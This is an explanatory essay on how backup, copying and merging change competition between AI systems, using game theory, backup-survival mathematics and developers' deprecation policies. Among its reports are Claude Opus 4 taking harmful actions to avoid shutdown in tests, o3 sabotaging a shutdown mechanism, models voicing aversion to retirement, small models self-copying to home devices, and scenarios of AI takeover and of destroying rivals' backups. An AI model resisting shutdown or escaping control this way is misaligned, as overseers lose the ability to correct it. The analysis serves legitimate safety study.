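# How Backup, Copying and Merging Change Competition Between AI Systems

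## What it means to copy, back up, split and merge an AI system

An AI system of the kind now in wide use is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. Whoever holds the file can duplicate it, store it, run it on many computers at once and, within limits, combine it with another. Biologists and economists built their theories of competition around agents that die, occupy one place at a time and cannot fuse with a rival. Even when two firms merge, the people in them remain separate, with separate interests. AI systems fit none of these assumptions, so it is unclear whether one system could still eliminate another, whether a thousand copies would compete as one agent or as a thousand, and whether two rivals might combine rather than fight.

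### Weights, instances, context and memory

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful output. The weights determine how the model behaves, so copying them copies the model. They do not change in ordinary use, even after the model has answered a million questions.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation, task and memory. Its context is the text it is working from, such as the user's instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier output. The model processes this text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token it computes intermediate results that later steps use. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) illustrate the quantity in *Where is the Mind?* with Llama 3 70B, a model they put at less than a twentieth the size of the leading systems. Its prediction at token 101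 draws on 64,000 separate channels (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. An instance halfway through a task therefore holds far more than the visible transcript, but running the same weights over the same transcript will reproduce most of it, apart from rounding differences.

Memory means whatever the system keeps from one conversation to the next, usually notes or files in ordinary storage. The software loads these into the context when a task requires them.

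A single GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic, can process several conversations in parallel, and successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres, so an instance does not correspond to one machine. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish the physical instance, which is the hardware running the model, from the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The virtual instance is the useful unit for questions about competition because only it has a task to pursue.

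There is no settled answer on which unit to call "the AI". *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, lists six candidates for the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, a collective of instances, the lineage (a system together with the copies and modified versions descended from it), the character, and the whole system including its tools and surroundings. The choice affects what counts as a loss. When a user closes a conversation for good, an instance ends, but the weights, the character and the lineage continue.

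### One model, saved, copied, divided, restored and merged

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights. Suppose a firm uses it as a research assistant.

The firm begins by making a backup, a stored copy of a system's weights and, where relevant, its memory, from which the firm can run the system again. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of software for running AI models, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, in a four-bit format. That comes to 1.4 terabytes. The files take up nearly 1.6 terabytes because some of the weights use a more precise format, but they still fit on one ordinary drive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a newer version, lists the same number of parameters.

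The backup preserves the weights exactly, but not the work that running instances had in progress, which takes more care to save. Most of K3's layers keep a running state of fixed size that each new token overwrites, so the software has to copy the state before that happens. Each copy takes as much space as the ordinary stored results for a few thousand tokens. vLLM therefore keeps copies only at chosen points, such as every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, and recomputes anything later from the text. Engineers do this for speed, but it amounts to a routine, partial backup of work in progress.

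Next the firm copies the weights to ten machines, which leaves the original unaffected. Over a network link of ten gigabits per second, each transfer takes a little over twenty minutes. Running each copy requires a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, on which K3 barely fits, or at least sixteen B200 chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price on November 28 at $10.85 an hour for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200. At those prices, an eight-chip B300 server costs about $87 an hour, or some $760,000 a year, and ten cost $7.6 million a year. Using sixteen B200s costs more, at about $152 an hour per copy.

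Storing a copy of an AI system is cheap, but the hardware to run it is scarce, though how scarce varies. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In the week that EconoTimes covered, the B300 became cheaper while three other Nvidia chips became more expensive. A glut lowers the price of running a copy, but running one still costs far more than storing one. If copyable systems compete, it will be for chips, electricity and the money to pay for them.

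The firm now gives each of the ten machines a different task. This is division, which means running one system as several instances that act separately. One machine can serve many conversations at once, but the extra nine add speed and capacity. At the start, the instances differ only in their instructions. By evening, one has read four hundred contracts and another has spent hours on a software fault. Their weights are still identical, but neither can access what the other found unless the other saved it to a shared memory. Without that memory, no single instance knows the whole job.

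Restoration means running a system again from a backup, and it loses whatever the system learned after the backup was made. Suppose a firm's machine fails at five o'clock and its memory was last backed up at noon. The firm recovers the complete weights but loses five hours of notes. If it also kept the transcript, it can recover most of what was lost by using computing time to process the text again. Restoration can also be useful when nothing has failed. For example, the firm could run the noon version alongside a five o'clock version that is still running.

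The last operation, merging, means making one system out of two or more by combining their weights, their knowledge or their goals, which are quite different operations. Averaging the weights of the ten instances would achieve nothing, because the weights are the same and don't contain what the instances learned that day. The firm wants to merge that knowledge. It could put all ten histories into one context, but K3's context holds at most a million tokens, and ten histories of 200,000 tokens make two million, so it would have to summarise them and lose detail. It could also train the model further on the ten records, which takes more computing and may alter behaviour unrelated to the tasks. Had the firm trained each copy separately on its own task, the ten sets of weights would differ, and it could try one of several methods for combining them, with some loss. Ten copies with the same goals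 have no goals to merge, while merging the goals of rivals that want different things looks more like a treaty than a technical procedure.

### Organisms that come close

Some of these processes have long existed in bacteria. In good conditions, a bacterium divides within half an hour into two cells with nearly identical genomes. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, meaning that traits pass between lineages rather than from parent to offspring. Microbiologists can also back up a bacterial culture by freezing it, then restore it years later and grow it in competition with its own descendants.

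Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has roughly 47,000 stems on one root system and is genetically a single tree. The tree survives when individual stems die, much as a model persists when instances end. Among organisms, slime moulds come closest to merging. In *Dictyostelium*, single cells that run out of food crawl together into one body, and about a fifth of them die forming a stalk that lifts the others up as spores. In *Physarum*, separate individuals can fuse into one giant cell.

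Making genetic duplicates is not new, and neither is spreading one individual over many bodies, but computers make both cheaper and faster. Copying a model also duplicates everything it learned in training, which is new. The cloned sheep Dolly had the genome of an adult ewe but the experience of a newborn lamb. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that nobody would have to raise copies of software minds to adulthood or train them in a profession.

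Restoring an AI system from a backup is new for the same reason. Thawing a frozen culture of microbes brings back an ancestral genome, but no animal can return to an earlier state of its own mind or work alongside that earlier self. Two animals with brains also can't merge what they have learned into one mind. People come closest by teaching, but teaching is slow and the two people remain separate.

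### Natural selection, singletons and takeover

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ, some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. A population that meets these conditions changes, whether or not its members have genes or are alive, because some heritable variants survive or multiply more than others.

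Selection needs at least two variants, such as K3 and a rival model, or K3 and a retrained version of itself, with customers renting more hardware for whichever earns more. If three of the firm's ten identical copies fail, no selection has taken place, because the makeup of the population hasn't changed. Copying makes offspring almost perfectly resemble their parent, but it doesn't produce variation by itself.

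Competition between AI systems could end in a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and it may contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals. Bostrom also says a singleton could arise without anyone setting it up, if all sufficiently advanced cultures or individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values. This possibility is relevant to copies of an AI system because they start out with the same values.

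A takeover happens when one AI system, or a group acting as one, gains control that neither humans nor other AI systems can reverse. A world republic formed by treaty would be a singleton without a takeover. An AI system that took over the Earth would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if independent space colonies were within reach.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge sorted possible futures along similar lines in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. In what he calls AI monotheism, one system improves itself until it far surpasses every other and holds all the power, so nearly everything depends on whether its goals suit humans. In AI polytheism, many systems, perhaps trillions, compete in some economic or military balance. Millidge thinks this second picture is more neglected, and he has some reason to expect it, because runaway self-improvement would require non-diminishing returns to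 intelligence and most real-world returns diminish.

He also pointed out that the balance is hard to analyse with existing tools, because economics and game theory assume that agents are indivisible. A standard model begins with a list of players, each with fixed preferences, and works out what they will do. If players can copy themselves or merge halfway through, a theory also has to explain who the players are. The two pictures also become harder to separate, because many systems that keep merging could end as one.

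### Emulated brains and trained models

The earliest detailed arguments about copyable minds concerned human brains reproduced in software, though trained models ended up being built first. Hanson supposed that designing artificial intelligence would prove so hard that people would first learn to scan a human brain, model each small part and run the whole as software, without understanding how it worked. He called the result an upload; others call it an emulation. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adopted this scenario and argued that groups of copies willing to sacrifice members for a shared aim would outcompete self-interested individuals.

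Much of Hanson's reasoning still applies to trained models, because it depends on a mind being software that does valuable work, which a trained model is. He expected backups to allow "near immortality" for those who could pay. He expected copying to matter more, because a population that can buy copies of itself grows as fast as it can find money and hardware. His example was a contract lawyer who accepts copying whenever the copy could earn a living. A few such lawyers are enough to push the wage in that trade down to the lowest that any of them will accept. He also foresaw piracy, since a single stolen copy could become millions.

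The assumptions about motives apply less well to trained models. An upload starts with a human being's wishes, including attachment to its own life, and much of the conflict in both papers comes from those wishes. Hanson has uploads weigh whether a copy's life would be worth living, and Shulman has to explain why an emulation would consent to deletion. A trained model's dispositions come from its training. They may include something like a wish to continue, since the training text is full of people who have one, but this has to be tested by experiment rather than simply inferred from human nature. Developers can also retrain a model far more easily than anyone in Hanson's scenario could redesign a brain. Today a model's owner, rather than the model itself, normally decides how many copies to run, so selection depends largely on what owners want.

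Emulations and present AI models also learn differently. A brain changes with everything it does, so emulated copies would start to drift apart immediately, in values as well as knowledge. To limit this, Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a short period and replacing it from a saved state. He also suggested saving a worker at its most productive moment and starting every short job from there. Present models already run in much the same way. Their weights stay fixed, each new conversation begins from the same saved state, and any drift is confined to the context and the memory. A trained model is therefore easier to restore and keep uniform than an emulation, at least until developers build systems whose weights keep changing as they work.

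Developers already merge trained models by combining their weights, although they don't understand the models much better than Hanson expected people to understand the brain. He mentioned merging distinct copies only as something that might become possible once people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially, and he thought it particularly hard to predict what would happen after that.

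## Backup and restoration: how hard it is to eliminate a competitor

Unlike an animal killed in a fight, an AI system that loses every running instance can start again the next day from a backup, so a rival can eliminate it permanently only by destroying every stored copy. How hard that is depends partly on the number of copies, but more on what they have in common.

### How long independent copies last

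Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated the expected survival time of anything with backups. In their model, each copy has the same probability p of failing in a given period, such as a year, independently of the others. The owner quickly replaces any that fail by copying a survivor. The system disappears only if all N copies fail in the same period, which has probability p^N.

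Suppose p, the chance of losing a given copy in a year, is 0.1. A single copy then lasts ten years on average. With three copies, the chance of losing them all in one year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so the system lasts about 1,000 years on average. With six copies, it lasts about a million years. These are averages, and a system with three copies still has nearly a 10% chance of losing all three in the same year at some point in the first century.

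Most of the gain comes from replacing the copies that fail. If nobody replaced them, three copies would last about 18 years on average and six only about 24. An attacker that can stop the owner from making new copies therefore doesn't need to destroy all the existing ones at once, because ordinary failures will probably eliminate them within a few decades.

If the number of copies stays fixed, they will eventually all be lost, even if the chance of that in any one year is only one in a million. For the system to have any chance of surviving forever, its owner has to keep adding copies fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time, which is very slow. Having N = log_a(t) copies in year t is enough if a is between 1 and 1/p, where p is the yearly chance of losing any one copy.

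With p = 0.1, a can be the square root of ten. The owner then adds two copies each time the year number grows tenfold: two copies in year 10, four in year 100, six in year 1,000 and twelve in year one million. The risk of losing everything in year t is at most 1/t², and a system that starts on this schedule in year 10 has at least a 90% chance of lasting forever. Adding only one copy per tenfold increase would be too few, because the yearly risk would be about 1/t and the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + ... grows without limit.

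### Events that reach every copy

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong call "in practice a very hard problem". Some dependence does little harm, because more copies can make up for it. If three of the six copies are in one building and always survive or burn together, they count as one copy. The system then has four copies in effect and lasts 10,000 years on average instead of a million. With ten copies, it would last a million years again, even if five of them were in that building.

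An event that destroys every copy does far more damage. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, on top of the 10% risk to each copy, the system's expected lifetime is at most 100 years, however many copies it has.

| Copies | Average survival if nobody replaces failed copies | If the owner replaces them | If the owner replaces them, with a 1% yearly risk to all copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
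| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 18 years | 1,000 years | 91 years |
| 6 | 24 years | 1,000,000 years | just under 100 years |

Doubling the copies from three to six adds only nine years in the last column. Halving the shared risk while keeping three copies would raise the average from 91 years to 167. Sandberg and Armstrong expected shared risks to dominate in reality and saw no advantage in adding copies past a certain point.

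One risk shared by all the copies is a fault in the software that manages them. If it fails to notice a lost copy, or replaces one with a faulty file, the number of good copies falls without anyone knowing. Software that keeps several copies identical can also spread a corrupted file or a deletion to all of them. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several independent systems for managing copies. A drive kept off the network is a simpler protection, but its copy goes out of date as soon as the system learns anything new. An owner who updates backups every minute loses little in a restoration, but is more likely to have saved the fault too.

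Ownership is another shared risk. One company usually controls every copy of a closed model (one whose weights aren't published), so a bankruptcy or an insider with enough access could affect them all. A cloud provider that holds both the working copy and the backups creates the same problem. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spreads this risk to some extent. Its *Model deprecations* page, which lists the models it still offers, covers services on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. That helps if one provider fails, but not if Anthropic makes a mistake.

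Running a model on several clouds doesn't protect it from a legal order either. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Rival developers can face the same authority. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI received a request to limit a new model to vetted partners.

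### Deletion, lost hardware and storage without use

The June order deleted nothing. For nineteen days Anthropic had the weights of Fable 5 and the chips to run it, but no customer could use it. A system can drop out of competition in this way while every backup is intact, so it helps to separate three kinds of defeat:

- Deletion: someone or something destroys every copy.
- Loss of hardware: the system's owner can no longer get the chips to run it, perhaps because a rival outbids the owner or a government seizes them.
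- Storage without use: the weights survive and the hardware exists, but whoever controls the hardware runs something else.

Backups protect mainly against deletion. If a model loses its hardware, it can be restored from a backup, but someone still has to pay for new machines. A backup doesn't help a stored model that nobody wants to run, because its file was never in danger.

An AI system that loses to a competitor mostly loses hardware and users, because those are scarce. A winner gains more by taking over Kimi K3's server, which it can use, than by deleting K3's files, which frees a single drive. Developers' treatment of their own models fits this pattern. Between November 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic retired twenty versions of Claude, saying this made room for new releases. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year. Requests to a retired model normally fail, although Anthropic has promised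 to keep the weights.

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, from ChatGPT twice. It first did so when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but brought the model back within days because users complained. In its announcement of the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said some of those users had needed more time to move their work to a new model. It removed GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), follows the campaign to save the model. One petition had nearly 24,000 signatures by October. Another disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5 by default and didn't let free users choose the older model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in 2025 because it had the hardware and enough users insisted. The model was just as capable in February,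 but OpenAI no longer thought the demand was worth serving.

These are decisions by owners about their own products. A hostile AI system might behave differently, since a rival that can come back remains a threat. In a speculative essay on war between advanced AI systems, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody argues that an attacker would map every backup, wait until it could confirm that it had found every copy, and then destroy them all in a single strike. It might use hacked robots or unwitting people to reach drives that aren't connected to anything.

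To eliminate a competitor, an attacker must find every backup. Even if it has an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten hidden copies, its chance of finding all ten is only 35%. If it waits to improve its odds, the target has time to make more copies. Reasoning alone can't tell the attacker which of many possible drawers holds a drive. Its best hope is a shared weakness, such as a list of every location. Someone has to keep such a record, because a backup that nobody can find is useless to its owner.

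A. Nobody concedes that complete destruction is hard to guarantee, and expects the winner to settle for suppressing its rival and watching for new copies. This seems more plausible, because a model as large as K3 can be stored in far more places than it can run. An attacker that controlled every server able to run the model could ignore the drives that store it. If many independent owners had such servers, a single hidden copy might be enough to restore the model, so the attacker would have much more reason to look for every copy. Smaller models are harder to suppress because they run on ordinary computers, which have many independent owners.

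### Who holds the backups

The developer normally decides what happens to the stored copies of a closed model. Anthropic has made the most explicit promise. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs, though he wanted practical ways to keep old models accessible too.

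Anthropic doesn't promise to keep running its retired models. It describes keeping their weights as a small, low-cost step, but the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception for that model, which paying users can still talk to and developers can apply to access. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing the same for every future model. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses about future development, but doesn't commit to acting on them.

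Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights has limits. The constitution it wrote to guide Claude's character and behaviour makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete a model, and says only that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights if the company closes. Deleting a model could also be the right choice. If a developer had to shut down a model because it was dangerous, a thief could still steal any weights the developer had kept.

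One of Anthropic's reasons for the policy was how models behaved in tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially if the new model didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. A promise to keep the weights may ease part of this problem, but it does little for a system that cares about what happens in the world, because a model in storage can't influence what its successor does. For different reasons, the essay *Model weight preservation* also doubts how much the policy directly benefits the models, though it welcomes the policy as a precedent.

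Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many Claude models, particularly older ones, still express strong aversion to retirement, while newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to a bad relationship with the company, but training could also have taught them to talk about retirement more calmly. Under either explanation, the decline in expressed aversion would not show that storage had satisfied whatever the older models wanted.

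OpenAI has made no comparable promise about GPT-4o. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked the company to publish the weights, or at least to publicly promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported in October that OpenAI had not responded. Customers who have trained their own versions of OpenAI's models are in an even weaker position, because OpenAI shuts those versions down on the same schedule as the underlying models. Retiring one model can therefore shut down every version built on it, however different those versions have become.

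Models with public weights come much closer to Sandberg and Armstrong's independent copies. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it whatever happens to Moonshot, and no company or court can reach every drive that holds a copy. K3 is therefore very hard to delete, but it can still fall out of use if the people who run it switch to K3.1 Pro.

An AI system might one day keep backups that no human owner controls. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may be able to copy themselves onto household devices, such as Android TVs and smart ovens, within months. Copies in thousands of homes would be hard to delete, but they would be far weaker competitors than the leading models, whose files are much too large for such devices.

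### What a restored system has lost

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious AI person called Shriya, who has a robot body and pays for an expensive backup each year. She dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made five months earlier. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Her companion Alaleh tells her what happened in between, but Shriya has to retake her knitting course.

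Schwitzgebel then considers older backups. If the backup is ten years old, a 25-year-old replaces a 35-year-old. If it dates from when Shriya was five, the restored child will probably grow into a very different person, and the accident looks much more like an ordinary death. He suggests that death would become a matter of degree for such beings, depending on how much the backup fails to restore.

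The months missing from a competitor's backup may include what it most needs to remember. Suppose a rival beat a system by exploiting a flaw. The restored version has the same flaw and no memory of the attack, so the rival, which remembers what worked, can repeat it. Outside records can help, as Alaleh helps Shriya, but only if they survived and someone has worked out what went wrong.

Restoration also puts agreements at risk. Schwitzgebel supposes that Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, and that the restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads giving them. He thinks she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old. Anyone dealing with a system that might be restored would want to settle in advance whether its promises still bind it afterward, and might ask for a deposit or for a human owner to guarantee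 the deal. A company that uses an AI system today remains bound by its own contracts, even if the software loses its record of them.

Crimes raise the same difficulty. The restored Shriya could argue that she is no more to blame for what her earlier self did in July than a duplicate made in March would be. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's essay objected that this rule would be easy to exploit. If Shriya didn't mind being replaced by her backup, she could commit a crime, restore herself and escape punishment. A competitor could cheat a partner in the same way.

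Schwitzgebel also imagines a villain who deletes Shriya's backup without anyone noticing. Her daily life doesn't change, and she may never need the file, but her next accident could now kill her permanently. An attacker could do the same to an AI system, quietly destroying its backups before attacking the running copies. An owner can guard against this by regularly restoring a backup to check that it works, which takes some computing time.

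A trained model loses less than Shriya in one respect, because its weights don't change in ordinary use. A copy restored after ten years would be as capable as on the day its owner stored it, and would lack only the notes and conversations made after that day. But Anthropic tells customers to move to another model before the old one retires, so a model that returns years later would have to win them back from newer systems, and would have no information about events since its training.

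## Long horizons: whether agents that need not die compete less

An AI system with good backups could face the same rivals for a very long time. Game theory gives two opposite predictions about how that affects conflict. Rivals who will keep meeting have a reason to treat each other well, because each can retaliate later. But if one can remove the other permanently, a longer future makes attacking more tempting, since the winner keeps the prize for longer.

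### Cooperation under the threat of retaliation

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so players who meet only once both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

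Players who meet repeatedly can do better. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let w be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever brings 3 points a round, which is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., or 3/(1 − w). Defecting now brings 5 points once and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good if w is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

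The weight combines a player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose both players are perfectly patient, but the game ends if either dies. If each independently has a 70% chance of surviving to the next round, the chance that both survive is 49%, so the weight is 0.49, just too low for cooperation. If backups raise each player's chance of survival to 99%, the weight rises to 0.98.

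Survival here has to mean continuing to interact with others. A model in storage earns nothing, and its former partners can neither reward nor punish it. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Opus 4.1, for example, but offered the model for only a year. An agent whose weights will be kept should consider the chance that it will be running next year and dealing with the same partners, which may be much lower than the chance that its weights survive.

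A known retirement date would be even worse for cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. Cooperation can survive if the players don't know when the game will end and think another round is likely enough. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with the payoffs above in which language models could exchange messages and didn't know when the game would end. Cooperation averaged 89% to 95% through round 15.

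Some models also respond to the length of the game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that a match would end after each round. For a perfectly patient player, those chances correspond to weights of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25 on the next round, so the threat of retaliation could support cooperation in all but the shortest matches. Google's Gemini models defected more as the expected future shortened. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly against hostile opponents as a result.

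Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still did so 57% of the time in the last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. Models facing the same payoffs and horizon behaved very differently, which suggests that training matters at least as much as the length of the game. Ten-round games played for points are also weak evidence of how a system would treat a rival over decades.

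### When victory is permanent

A rival can retaliate only if the attack leaves it able to. Suppose two systems compete for a resource worth 10 a round. If they share it, each gets 5 but uses 1 to guard its half, which leaves 4. If one attacks, it has a 50% chance of winning the whole 10 in every round from then on, with no need to guard it. If it loses, it gets nothing. The attacker also uses up 20 in the war, whether it wins or loses.

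Sharing is worth 4/(1 − w) and attacking is worth 5/(1 − w) − 20 on average. Attacking is better once w exceeds 0.95.

| Weight on the next round | Value of sharing | Average value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | −10 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 480 |

The loss from the war stays at 20 while the value of everything after it grows, so a sufficiently patient agent can almost ignore the loss. The gain from fighting comes entirely from no longer having to guard. If the two systems trusted each other enough to stop guarding, each would get 5 a round from sharing, the same as the average from fighting, so the war would only waste 20.

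Economists reached this result while studying human wars. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) argues that two sides can rationally choose war even when neither misjudges the other, because doing better than an opponent today can also mean doing better tomorrow. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) derives a general threshold for war in a model where the loser drops out permanently. If war destroys D, and the two sides together spend A on arms in each period of peace, they fight when the weight on the future exceeds D/(A + D). This threshold falls when arms spending is higher or war is less destructive.

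They tested the prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two students competed for 100 points a round and each spent 30 on arms, so an even split left each with 20. If either chose to fight, the conflict destroyed 30 points in the first round, but the winner received all 100 in every later round and the loser received nothing. The formula puts the threshold at 30/(60 + 30), or one third. The students saw only the neutral labels "split" and "flip". They chose to fight 27% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 63% when it had a 50% chance of continuing after each round and 66% when it had a 75% chance. One student was enough to start a fight, so the share of pairs that stayed at peace fell from 51% to 8%.

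Pedro Dal Bó had earlier used the same three probabilities in a prisoner's dilemma and found the opposite, that cooperation increased as the future grew longer. People seem to respond to whether the loser can retaliate. Trust could not develop in the conflict experiment, though, because each student chose only once per match and a peaceful split in the first round applied to all later ones.

Patience can also cause a war when one side is growing stronger. Dustin Tingley of Harvard found in a model, and then in laboratory experiments, that a higher chance of repeated play led to more wasteful outcomes when bargaining strength shifted over time. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of winning a war today but expects a newer rival to overtake it. If it keeps the peace, it gets 5 of the 10 available this round and only 2 in each later round. With a weight of 0.9, peace is worth 5 + 18 = 23,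 while war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 after subtracting 20 for the damage it does. Even if the rival gave up the whole 10 this round, peace would be worth only 28. The rival could promise more later, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it is stronger. With a weight of 0.5, peace is worth 7 and war is worth −10, so a less patient system would accept its decline. AI developers replace their leading models so often that a system could easily be in this position.

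All these wars are attractive because the loser never regains its share. Backups make that less certain. Return to the two systems that share for 4 a round, and suppose that the loser of a war has a chance r of coming back in each later round, after which the two share as before. On average, attacking gains 1 a round while the victory lasts, so it is worthwhile only if w × (1 − r) exceeds 0.95. If r is 5% or more, attacking is never worthwhile, however patient the attacker is. The victory then lasts at most 20 rounds on average, so the average gain can't exceed the 20 lost by attacking.

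Backups give an agent a longer future, which makes a permanent victory more valuable, but they also make such a victory harder to achieve because the loser can be restored. The loser's chance of a comeback depends largely on whether the winner controls all the hardware that could run it.

### A society that can replace 90% of its members

Shulman's paper on emulations extends the argument from two agents to two societies. In Shulman's scenario, either society can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attacker's members care about their own survival, the 90% chance of death gives them strong reason not to strike. If they are instead copies that accept deletion for a shared aim, the society can replace those killed as it builds new hardware with the spoils of war. Shulman considers this no worse for them than the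 deletion and replacement they go through every day.

Growing back from 10% to 100% takes a little over three doublings. In an economy that doubled every month, close to what Shulman thought emulations might make possible, recovery would take less than four months. If doubling took two years, recovery would take nearly seven years. To a very patient society, even seven years is a small one-off loss, like the 20 in the earlier example.

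The conclusion depends on whether the society could rebuild. Stored copies might survive a war, but making new chips to run them requires specialised factories, electricity and a long chain of suppliers. Weapons that destroyed 90% of a society's servers would probably destroy much of this infrastructure too. It is also unclear what spoils would remain after a strike that completely destroyed the other side.

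The remaining 10% of the hardware must also be usable. Servers without electricity or spare parts can't restart an economy, however many minds are stored on them. A third power could attack while the winner was weak. Shulman also assumes that only one of the two societies has replaceable members. If the defender had hidden backups and somewhere to run them, a first strike would not eliminate it, and the attacker might lose most of its capacity for a temporary advantage.

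Shulman gives several reasons why members might accept deletion. Some people believe that a person survives if a sufficiently similar copy does. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Other members might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if a copy could take over their projects. A society could also select and train its members to hold these attitudes.

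Trained models don't always accept shutdown in experiments. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, discuss tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a warning that they were the only copy and would never run again after shutdown. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. That would give Shulman's argument some support, since such a model would care less about losing one copy if others survived. But the warning had only a small effect, and may simply have made shutdown sound more dramatic.

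An agent's goals also affect whether another copy can replace it. A woman who wants to climb Mount Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when her friend climbs it. An instance that wants a particular user to get help may be content for a copy to provide it, but an instance that wants to be the one who helps may not be. Shulman's society needs members that are content for a copy to act in their place. It must also either have no human population or not care about it, because nobody can restore people from a backup.

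Copies that accept being reset might also prevent the war. Shulman proposes that two powers that distrust each other enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The teams would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering, and any member could alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent secret codes. Each side would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. If this worked, the two powers could spend less on guarding against each other. In the earlier example, sharing would then bring each close to 5 a round, and even a very patient agent would have little to gain from a permanent victory.

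### Reputation when identities are cheap

If there are more than two competitors, an attacker that eliminates one still has to deal with the others. They can refuse to trade with it or combine against it, but only if they know what it did and can recognise it.

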